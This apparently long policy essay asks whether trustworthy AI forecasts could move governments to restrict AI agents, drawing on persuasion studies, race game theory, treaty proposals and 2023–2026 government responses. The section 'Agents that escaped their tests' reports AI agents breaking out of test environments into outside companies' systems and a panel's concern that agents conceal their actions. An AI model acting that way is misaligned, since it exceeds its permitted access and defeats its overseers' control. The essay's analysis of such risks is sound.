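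In Bengio's experience, newspaper articles and television interviews do not change people's basic beliefs about AI. He says it takes hours of almost one-to-one conversation, in which he can answer each person's objections with evidence. He thinks short public messages can catch attention only by addressing existing worries, such as jobs and children, and that governments may then regulate those issues without addressing the larger danger. He also prefers not to give his own probability of catastrophe, because he knows of no scientific data from which to calculate one.

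Alexander's results do not contradict this, because his essays shifted readers' views a little, whereas Bengio is talking about changing someone's outlook. But people who give Bengio hours of their time are probably already open to persuasion, and nobody has compared them with a similar group who only read an article.

Experiments published in 2025 offer a better comparison. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with language models, and a conversation changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a short written message from the same model. This supports Bengio's preference for conversation, though the written messages also changed opinions. The training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

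Bengio cannot spend hours with every minister, but a predictor could answer each minister's questions about its forecast for as long as the minister wanted, and it would not be trained to win the argument.

Knowing the arguments may not be enough either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those least familiar with safety research were also the least worried. This may be because reading the research worried people, or because people who were already worried chose to read it. Bengio had known the arguments for more than a decade before he acted on them. He says he had wanted to feel good about his work, and that after the release of ChatGPT, love for his children changed his mind more than reasoning did.

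### From tax letters to restrictions on AI agents

The clearest case of research changing policy involved a letter that cost little, hardly anybody opposed, and a mayor could introduce alone. Restricting AI agents would be expensive and controversial, and would need the cooperation of other states. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so the evidence that they matter comes from comparing quite different studies. That evidence is consistent with the history of warnings, in which governments acted most readily when precautions were cheap.

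*Encouraging politicians to act on climate* (Pereira, Giger and colleagues, 2025) suggests three reasons why local politicians hold back on climate policy: they misjudge what voters want, expect the credit to arrive too late, and doubt the people giving them information. A trusted predictor would mainly address the third. It might help with the first by forecasting how voters would react, but it could not make the credit for preventing a catastrophe arrive before an election.

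Researchers are starting to study harder decisions. *Mobilizing Climate Change Legislation in Brazil*, a trial due to end in December 2026, covers 2,500 municipalities and tests whether different messages and pressure from citizens lead legislators to introduce and pass a climate adaptation bill. Passing a law demands more of legislators than a letter does, although the researchers supply the bill ready-made.

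None of these studies tested a warning of catastrophe from a source with a proven record, which is what the forecasting reply proposes. Most tested a single talk, table or summary. They cannot show how officials would respond to a predictor they had relied on for years and seen prove right about hospital demand, tax revenue and floods.

Researchers could test part of this fairly cheaply. They could give several hundred local governments a predictor to use for everyday questions and, after a year, show a random half of them its full record. They would then give every government the same pair of forecasts about a serious local danger, such as the risk of a dam failing with and without repairs. The researchers could measure k in both groups and count how many governments paid for the repairs. If seeing the record made no difference, there would be little reason to expect it to make one for AI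 agents. If it made a large difference, supporters of the forecasting reply would have their first direct evidence, though repairing a dam does not require a government to give up an industry that its rivals are keeping.

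## Whether rival states would restrict agents together

A government that believes AI agents are likely to cause a catastrophe can still let its companies build them because it expects a rival to build them anyway. Heads of AI companies describe the same problem. In January 2026 someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, use this exchange to introduce a mathematical model of such races, which they think may also apply to states.

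### A game between two states

Suppose two states must each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to build powerful agents or hold back. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if one or both build. The point values that follow are invented. In a catastrophe, each state loses 100 points. If there is no catastrophe, a state that builds alone gains 10 points and the state that held back loses 10, but if both build, neither gains or loses points.

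The table shows one state's average payoff.

| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 0 | −10 − 90p |
| State builds | 10 − 110p | −100p |

For example, a sole builder gets 10 with probability 1 − p and −100 with probability p, which averages 10 − 110p.

If p is below 1/11 (about 9%), each state does better by building, whatever its rival does. Both therefore build and each expects to lose 100p, although neither would have lost anything if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this view of the race to people who want their country to win it, and argues that they overestimate the prize and underestimate how much their country's racing encourages the other side.

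Above 9%, building alone no longer pays. A state now prefers to hold back if its rival does. It still prefers to build if the rival builds, because the catastrophe is equally likely either way and building at least keeps it from falling behind. This is an assurance game, in which restraint pays only if the state thinks its rival will restrain with a probability above

(1 − p) / (10p).

| Chance of catastrophe | How likely the rival must be to restrain |
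|---|---|
| 5% | No probability is high enough |
| 10% | 90% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 50% | 10% |

At an estimate of 5%, therefore, neither government would keep a promise to hold back, however much it trusted the other. A forecast that raised both estimates to 30% would lead both to keep the promise if they had at least moderate trust in each other. But the forecast wouldn't create that trust. Two governments that both accept the 30% figure will still race if each sees only a one in five chance that the other will hold back.

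The 9% boundary depends on the invented payoffs. If a catastrophe cost 1,000 points instead of 100, mutual restraint could hold once the risk reached about 1%, and at a 10% risk a state would need to be only 9% confident that its rival would also show restraint. The boundaries are much higher in the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). If players must choose between always playing safe and never playing safe, both play unsafe when the maximum risk is below about 52% and both play safe when it is above about 92%. Between those levels, either outcome is stable.

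### How much danger a second builder adds

In the game, two builders are no more likely to cause a catastrophe than one. This is reasonable if the main uncertainty is whether anyone can control such agents at all. But each builder might run a separate risk of an accident. If that risk is 30% each, two builders together create a risk of 1 − 0.7² = 51%. A state whose rival builds would then expect −51 from building and −37 from holding back, so it should hold back even though its rival doesn't. Restraint is then the better choice whenever each builder's risk, p, is above 10%, whatever the rival does.

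The truth is probably somewhere between these cases. To help find out where, officials could ask a predictor how much one more builder would add to the risk. If the rival alone creates a 30% risk, holding back alone is the better choice for a state whose own project would add more than seven percentage points. A government that learned its project would add that much would have a reason to stop, even if it didn't trust any other state to do the same.

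### When only one government believes the forecast

Suppose one state accepts the 30% figure and the other thinks the risk is 3%. The doubtful state will build whatever the other does. The state that believes the forecast knows this, and in the original game it will build too, since building gives it −30 and holding back gives it −37. So the forecast doesn't change what either state does, even though one government believes it.

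The same thing can happen when both governments believe the forecast but neither knows that the other does. If each thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is convinced, rather than the 23% they need, both build. A public forecast is therefore more useful than a secret briefing, because each government then knows the other has seen it, though not whether the other believes it. Closing one of its own projects would be better evidence that a government believes the forecast.

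Rivals also differ in strength. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a leading state and a lagging one that choose between a moratorium on superintelligent AI and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. They vary how bad each state thinks losing control would be. If both think it bad enough, both pause. If neither does, both race, which is most likely when they are almost level. In a third case, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and would probably win anyway, while the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it. A predictor would then mainly have to convince the laggard.

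### Restraint that a rival can see

States do not really choose once and in the dark, which helps. If one state stops first and its rival can see this, the rival compares 0 for stopping with 10 − 110p for building, and stops too if it thinks p is above 9%. The state that goes first still takes a chance, but a smaller one. If it builds, its rival will surely build as well, so it should stop if the chance that the rival follows is above

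(1 − p) / (1 + 9p).

This is 47% when p is 10%, compared with 90% when neither can see the other's choice. When p is 30%, it is 19%.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. When the danger is low, both race. When it is moderate, they may either race or slow down together, and when it is high, only slowing down is stable. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, slowing down together becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds.

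Their earlier model has a similar result for trust. Each firm suspects the other may be a fanatic that never stops. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster strikes, even if neither is a fanatic. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it also means each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

### Experiments with a hidden threshold

Governments might also learn from a predictor where the danger begins. Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that knowing such a threshold can greatly change behavior, but only if it is known very precisely.

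Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each, and every chip bought earned each group member €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. The students made nonbinding pledges before buying. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only the range from which a computer would draw it at random.

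| Threshold | Result among ten groups | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Eight avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Four certainly avoided it, and six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | One reduced the risk by 7% | 18% |

Barrett and Dannenberg predicted the sudden change between the second and third rows. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 that comes back. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of ten chips, each chip in that range removes a tenth of the risk of losing €15, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. In a range of 20 chips, it is worth only €0.75 to the buyer, less than it costs. The group of ten would still gain €7.50 from it, but each player would rather somebody else bought it. In the model, a chip stops being worth its cost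 to the buyer once the range exceeds 15 / 0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips.

The two had already found, in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), that players cooperated just as well when they did not know how much a catastrophe would cost them, but that cooperation collapsed when they did not know the threshold that would trigger it. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when everyone knows the threshold, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". The pledges in the table also suggest that exact knowledge can create some trust, since players who knew the threshold nearly always kept their word.

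A forecast would reach governments that are already competing. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment closer to that situation. In it, 240 people received $40 each and played in groups of six for ten rounds. If a group failed to reach its threshold, its players lost 90% of the money they had left. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly received a warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds.

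| What the group knew | Average total contribution | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold is $120 | $119 | 9 of 10 |
| Threshold is between $0 and $240 | $101 | 3 of 10 |
| The same, then a warning that it is between $84 and $156 | $109 | 4 of 10 |
| The same, then a warning that it is between $108 and $132 | $124 | 7 of 10 |

The narrower warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but the difference between seven successful groups and three could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups that got this warning reached $132, even though contributing $22 each would have made them completely safe. The players also had good reason to believe the warning, because it came from the people running the game.

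### Could a forecast about AI be that exact?

To identify a threshold, a predictor would have to estimate how capable an agent can become before people lose control of it. A 30% chance of catastrophe does not specify that level. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups sometimes avoided catastrophe when they knew the threshold to within about 3%, but never when they knew it only to within about 7%.

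Treaty proposals usually measure AI by the amount of computation used in training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, concedes that nobody knows how much computation would produce dangerous abilities. It also cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, even a perfect figure would be 3% too high after ten days.

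States could limit abilities instead, but they would have to agree on what to call them. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access*, points out that a recent US executive order defines "super intelligence" as all AI, so the term can no longer serve as the threshold for closer checks.

But the experiments may overstate the problem, because how exact the threshold must be depends on what players stand to lose. If the catastrophe had cost each student €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would have been at a range of about 158 chips, and even the vaguest threshold in the experiment would have been exact enough. Governments that thought they were risking everyone's lives could therefore cooperate on a rough estimate, unless they also expected enormous gains from each further step. Barrett and Dannenberg did not vary the loss, so nobody knows whether players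 would behave this way.

States could also agree on a limit far below any plausible danger. The students could likewise have aimed for 160 chips when the threshold was between 140 and 160, but they relied on one another to contribute the last chips. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when a threshold is uncertain, agreements need enforcement, such as the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty.

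### Forecasts that make a race more dangerous

Even accurate information can increase the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the team's safety level.

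Take two teams that think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and whose capabilities can each be anything from 0 to 2. The model's formulas then give these risks:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

Teams that know neither side's capability have no reason to give up safety for a small advantage. When both capabilities are public, the leader gives up just enough safety to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.3, for example, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70%.

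*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that this result depends on assuming that the top team always wins. Its model adds luck, so a weaker team sometimes makes the discovery first. Teams that learn they are close still cut corners, but teams that learn they are far apart cut fewer, and the second effect is usually larger. Public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is then safer than private knowledge, except when a small lead almost guarantees victory. The paper cites Albert Einstein, who later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

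All of this concerns knowledge of who is ahead rather than forecasts of catastrophe, but the same predictor could answer questions about both. A government that bought it to learn about the danger could also ask how many months its rival needs to catch up, and an answer of two months might frighten it more than the 30% chance of catastrophe.

A forecast of catastrophe also draws attention to how powerful agents are. Suppose the forecast raises a government's estimate of p from 10% to 30%, but also convinces it that it would gain 40 points by building alone and lose 40 if it were left behind. In the game, the confidence it needs in its rival then rises from 90% to 93%, so the warning makes cooperation slightly harder.

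Roussel and colleagues similarly find that, in their model, states that are sure superintelligent AI is possible are more inclined to race, while moderate doubt makes a pause possible because neither side can be certain of winning. A forecast that superintelligent AI will work and may kill everyone would remove that doubt. Officials could reduce this problem by also asking the predictor what a builder would gain if it kept control, and how likely it is to keep control. If a builder would probably lose control before it gained much, officials should publish both answers together.

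### Whose predictor would a rival trust?

Since Canada and Germany are funding LawZero, Chinese officials would have an obvious reason to distrust its forecasts, especially one implying that China should stop building AI agents. American officials might distrust the forecasts too if they thought Canada wanted to hold back American companies.

Any government could independently check the proofs and program outputs in the predictor's training data. But Bengio told 80,000 Hours that these mainly teach the system how to talk about facts, and that engineers would decide which other sources count as verified, one database at a time. A rival government would also want to know which newspapers, speeches and languages the engineers included and what they left out.

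A distrustful government could check the predictor in several ways, some more informative than others. Running a copy of the finished system would show only that nobody altered the answers on the way, because the copy has all the faults of the original. Retraining the system from the same data would expose a hidden change to the program. Retraining it on data the government had chosen itself would test whether the forecast depended on someone else's choice of data. Neither government could easily dismiss the result if predictors trained in Beijing and Montréal gave 28% and 30%. If they gave 2% and 30%, officials could at least look for the theory or data that caused the difference.

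This would be expensive, since Bengio expects training a full-scale model from scratch to cost billions of dollars. It would also be risky, because anyone who has a good predictor can turn it into an agent. LawZero would be giving a rival state something close to the technology it hopes that state will give up. Bengio also says that safe and reliable AI could give middle-sized countries leverage in negotiations. A country that wants to use the predictor as leverage will be reluctant to share copies, and without copies its rivals have less reason to believe the forecasts.

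Rival states would avoid some of this by building the predictor together. Their scientists have worked together on dangerous technology before. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading Chinese and Western researchers, with the Pugwash conferences, which won the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for their work on arms control. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the United Nations also has a scientific panel on AI, which has 40 members from every region and is co-chaired by Bengio. Such a panel could choose the predictor's data and questions. But these groups produce statements and reports, while a joint predictor would require states to share computers, staff and secrets.

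### Inspectors and treaties

A treaty with inspections could supply the trust that a forecast does not. Bengio wants a treaty that states would prefer to no treaty even if they don't trust each other, and the game shows how that could work. Suppose a government is sure that its rival will cheat, but inspectors have some chance of finding the secret project and stopping it in time. Keeping to the treaty is then like stopping first and hoping that the rival follows. The treaty is better than an open race if inspectors stop at least 47% of secret projects when p is 10%, or 19% when p is 30%. A government that believes a forecast of a higher p can therefore accept less reliable inspections.

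Penalties could deter a government that doesn't believe the forecast. A state that puts the risk at 3% expects to gain 10 − 3.3 = 6.7 points by building in secret while its rival holds back. If inspectors catch and stop half of such projects, a penalty of more than 6.7 points would make the state expect to lose by building.

Scher and colleagues set out the most detailed plan for such a treaty. The US and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs using more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and approves and monitors runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. By their figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. Governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more chips outside a monitored building than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

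The plan would also restrict research, because better algorithms could otherwise make the limit on computation ineffective. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could watch for violations through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They admit restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that tracking researchers could help an authoritarian government.

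Inspectors would still find it hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work, as Scher acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the treaty. Bello adds that companies often don't release their most capable models, so other governments can't see what they would be trying to regulate. Because the treaty lets existing chips keep running, a state that left it might be able to build a dangerous system before others could respond.

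Training a predictor as large as DeepSeek-R1 would also break the treaty's upper limit. Unless negotiators made an exception, the predictor would have to be trained before the treaty took effect, and its supporters would have to hope that it persuaded governments before their rivals built something dangerous.

### Holdouts

More than two states may be able to build powerful agents, which makes trust harder. Suppose ten states can and the payoffs stay the same, so that restraint fails if even one other state builds. At p = 30%, a government needs a 23% chance that all nine others will hold back. If they decide independently, each must be about 85% likely to hold back, because 0.85⁹ ≈ 0.23. At p = 10%, each must be about 99% likely to do so.

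Scher and colleagues hope to avoid this problem by starting with the two strongest states, which could then bring in others with security guarantees, access to approved AI and the threat of sanctions. They estimate that if the US stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, and that an agreement limited to the US and China would gain a couple of years. If a state refused to join, the coalition would first restrict chip exports to it, then turn to diplomacy and economic sanctions. If these failed, members could disrupt that state's AI project by other means, which Scher says in his talk could include destroying infrastructure.

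A predictor could help members decide when such a step was justified, and they might find a public forecast easier to act on than one government's secret intelligence. But the state under threat would have the strongest reason to call the predictor biased. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, though they think it would if leaders understood the danger. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that gives this approach some support. Groups that had to reach a target halfway through were modestly more likely to reach the final one.

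### Bengio's coalition

Bengio's own plan would ideally start with democracies and later grow to include the whole world. He wants perhaps ten governments to develop advanced AI together under a treaty, with enough members that no single one can control it. The Logic's *Bengio says Canada can’t go it alone* reports his warning that Canada must join with like-minded democracies or face domination by the US, China and their technology companies.

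Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects that inspectors need to look where the risks are, which may not be where governments already trust one another. It adds that states are more likely to accept rules they helped to write. The objection is serious if the coalition is meant to restrict agents, because a treaty between Canada and Europe would not stop a project in California or Shenzhen. Wiblin raised a different concern with Bengio, that 20 governments with powerful AI might dominate everyone else.

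The coalition could still make cooperation easier from outside the race by building a safe substitute for agents, because other states would then give up less by restricting them. Suppose the substitute cuts both the gain and the loss in the game from 10 points to 2. At a forecast risk of 10%, the confidence a government needs in its rival then falls from 90% to 18%. Tripling the forecast risk to 30% without a substitute would lower it less, to 23%.

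A replacement for the restricted agents would have to be available to both rivals and nearly as useful as the agents they gave up. A predictor that only answers questions would probably not be enough. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the safe agent he plans is the most ambitious part of his program and might take years rather than months.

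## How governments have responded to AI warnings so far

Governments have received prominent warnings about advanced AI every year since 2023, many from the people who build it. Their responses are the most direct evidence on whether a better warning would persuade them. This evidence is incomplete, because none of the warnings came from an AI system with a proven forecasting record.

Some responses require a government to give up much more than others. A speech requires almost no sacrifice, and a research grant may fund something the government wanted anyway. Disclosure rules make developers report what they are building and how they tested it, but leave them free to build it. For trustworthy forecasts to work as proposed, they would have to persuade governments to set binding limits on building agents, and as of early December 2026 no state appears to have adopted any.

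### Open letters and summits

In an open letter published in March 2023, tens of thousands of people asked AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading company did so. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

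Eight days after the May statement, the British government announced a summit on AI safety. At the summit that November, 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain also set up an institute to test models, and President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs to the US government.

The statement may have contributed to this, but Britain's prime minister had met the heads of the same three companies six days before it appeared. ChatGPT had made AI front-page news months earlier.

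President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. Another statement, released that October and signed by more than 100,000 people, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. Two months later, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

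### Reports by scientists

The 2023 summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review chaired by Bengio. The first edition came out in January 2025, less than two weeks before a summit in Paris where the US and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that fretting about safety would not win the future of AI. Britain objected that the declaration did too little on security and global governance, so the refusals were not only a response to the science.

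About 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which runs to 220 pages and recommends no policies, according to the Transformer article *Yoshua Bengio*. Bengio said that several dangers had been only theoretical until that year, and that it was now up to policymakers to act. He did not expect the summit in India that followed to produce a treaty.

The UN's scientific panel on AI works much faster than the IPCC, partly because the UN does not have to approve its findings. It published its first brief about two months after the incident it examined. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI for 134 developing countries, warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels lose authority unless they balance scientific independence with political legitimacy.

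These reports are a weak test of whether trustworthy AI forecasts could persuade governments, because they review evidence and describe disagreements but don't give the probability of catastrophe under each policy.

### A scenario that reached the vice president

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, is a closer match. It describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and lose control of the AI that results. In one ending the developers keep racing and AI kills almost everyone, and in the other they slow down in time.

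Some of the writers had forecasting records. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a year-by-year forecast in 2021 that anticipated much about later chatbots, and Eli Lifland had done very well in forecasting tournaments.

In May 2025 Vance told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Two months later the White House published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*.

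One reader's response is limited evidence, and Vance did not say how likely he thought the scenario was. But a warning from forecasters with a track record had reached one of the most powerful officials in the world, and the reason he gave for hesitating was a rival state, a concern that a more accurate forecast would not have removed.

The forecasters seem to have drawn a similar lesson. In July 2026 Kokotajlo's organization published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which things go better. The scenario depends on the US and China reaching an agreement by 2029, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of CeSIA, an AI safety think tank.

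### Agents that escaped their tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had played a part in an earlier incident at RubyGems, a public software library. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had reached other organizations' real systems during similar tests.

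The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI studied the Hugging Face break-in and announced its findings in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Bengio, its co-chair, said researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel said the immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

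Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject this emphasis. They think OpenAI failed to supervise its own experiment and that the panel neglected a proven remedy, legal liability for companies. A minister who agrees with them would penalize OpenAI and might see no reason to restrict agents in general. Even after a real incident, officials therefore still have to decide what caused it, as they did with Covid-19 and virus research.

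Officials have certainly noticed the warnings. AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly in September, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Security Council also held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

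Bengio told the Council that the agents had done things that would be crimes if a person did them. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, asked governments for common safety standards. Altman said humanity could lose control of the future to AI.

The governments present disagreed about what to do. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the companies were right and promised to seek global standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technological cliques and urged countries to promote open-source models. Anyone can copy an open-source model, so this policy would make a later restriction on agents harder to enforce.

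Three days later, the US and China announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and scheduled talks on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). This is a small step, but each government could use the channel to learn how seriously the other takes the dangers of AI.

### What governments have adopted

In May, before the July break-in, the White House drafted an order that would have given the government up to 90 days with powerful new models before their wider release. Trump withdrew the draft over concern that the delay would weaken American companies against China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The order he signed on June 2 allows 30 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

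Companies may decline to take part. The order explicitly creates no mandatory licensing, according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). It selects models by their ability to carry out cyberattacks, which is only one of the dangers agents pose. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* treats the order as evidence that the administration had little desire to regulate after briefly considering licenses. Klare, by contrast, sees a more careful approach in the order and in a national security memorandum issued four days later (*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*).

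Trump's statements changed often that fall. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). The following week he dismissed AI oversight as a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). On October 4 he announced a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will consult consumers, religious organizations and AI companies, among others (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

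In early November Trump said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

Congress may be more willing to act after Democrats, who won both houses in November, take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) considers strong legislation much more likely than before, though Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house.

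The European Union has gone furthest with binding rules. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can order a model off the market. But the law does not limit how capable companies can make their agents.

The EU has also postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. Some will now apply from December 2027 and others from August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay shows that governments can postpone a restriction after passing it, but it is weak evidence of how the EU would treat a forecast of catastrophe, because these duties mainly address everyday harms.

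China requires companies to register public chatbots and assess their security before offering them, but officials have used these rules largely to control content. In November 2026 the economic planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warns that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything, but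 it is some evidence against the assumption of some American officials that China will never take the danger seriously.

Canada and Germany have committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, which is developing the kind of AI predictor that trustworthy forecasts would require. That is far more than the 30 million US dollars LawZero raised from its first donors, according to The Logic. Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that LawZero will use part of the money to open a Berlin office and secure computing power in Canada. Neither government has promised to follow the predictor's forecasts.

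UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in November for shared methods of checking AI risks and an international framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Only states can adopt such a framework. Guterres had warned in September that isolated and unverifiable pauses would not solve the problem.

| Government or body | Words | Money or institutions | Disclosure and testing | Binding limits on building agents |
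|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Hoax", then some openness to guardrails | Task force | Voluntary 30-day early access | None |
| European Union | Support for regulation | Commission office for AI | Mandatory for the most powerful models | None, but can withdraw models from sale |
| China | *Qiushi* warning, promise of laws | Not announced for this purpose | Registration and security checks for public services | None |
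| Britain | Plan for G20 standards | Testing institute | Mostly voluntary | None |
| Canada and Germany | Support for safe AI | Up to C$300 million for LawZero | EU rules apply in Germany | None |
| United Nations | Call for a framework | Scientific panel | No power to require it | No power to impose them |

### What moved officials

No decision in the table can be traced clearly to a forecast. The dates rule out some of the other explanations but leave several open.

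Support for LawZero began before the July break-in. Canada and Germany had named it as a possible partner in February, according to *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (Government of Canada, 2026). The declaration was mostly about reducing dependence on foreign technology, so the two governments might have wanted a homegrown AI laboratory even if Bengio had never warned about agents. The break-in could still have increased the amount of support or made it easier to justify.

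The American order of June 2 also came before the break-in. Officials were responding to AI's growing ability to find and exploit software flaws, which they could see in tests. Concern about China then helped shorten the review period from the original 90 days to 30. Pressure from companies may have helped too, as some in the industry wanted 14 days.

Trump's task force is much harder to explain. He announced it 20 days after the "hoax" remark. In between, the UN panel published its brief, the Security Council met, and Trump held a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping. He also met the heads of the largest American AI companies the week before the announcement, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The midterm elections were 30 days away. Any one of these, or several together, could have persuaded him.

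Voters clearly mattered to some politicians, since candidates of both parties campaigned on AI. But these candidates talked mostly about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer judged that AI decided few races outside some local contests and ballot measures. The G7 countries had a similar focus. According to the CeSIA essay, they made child safety their main AI priority, and their ministers' declaration did not mention loss of control.

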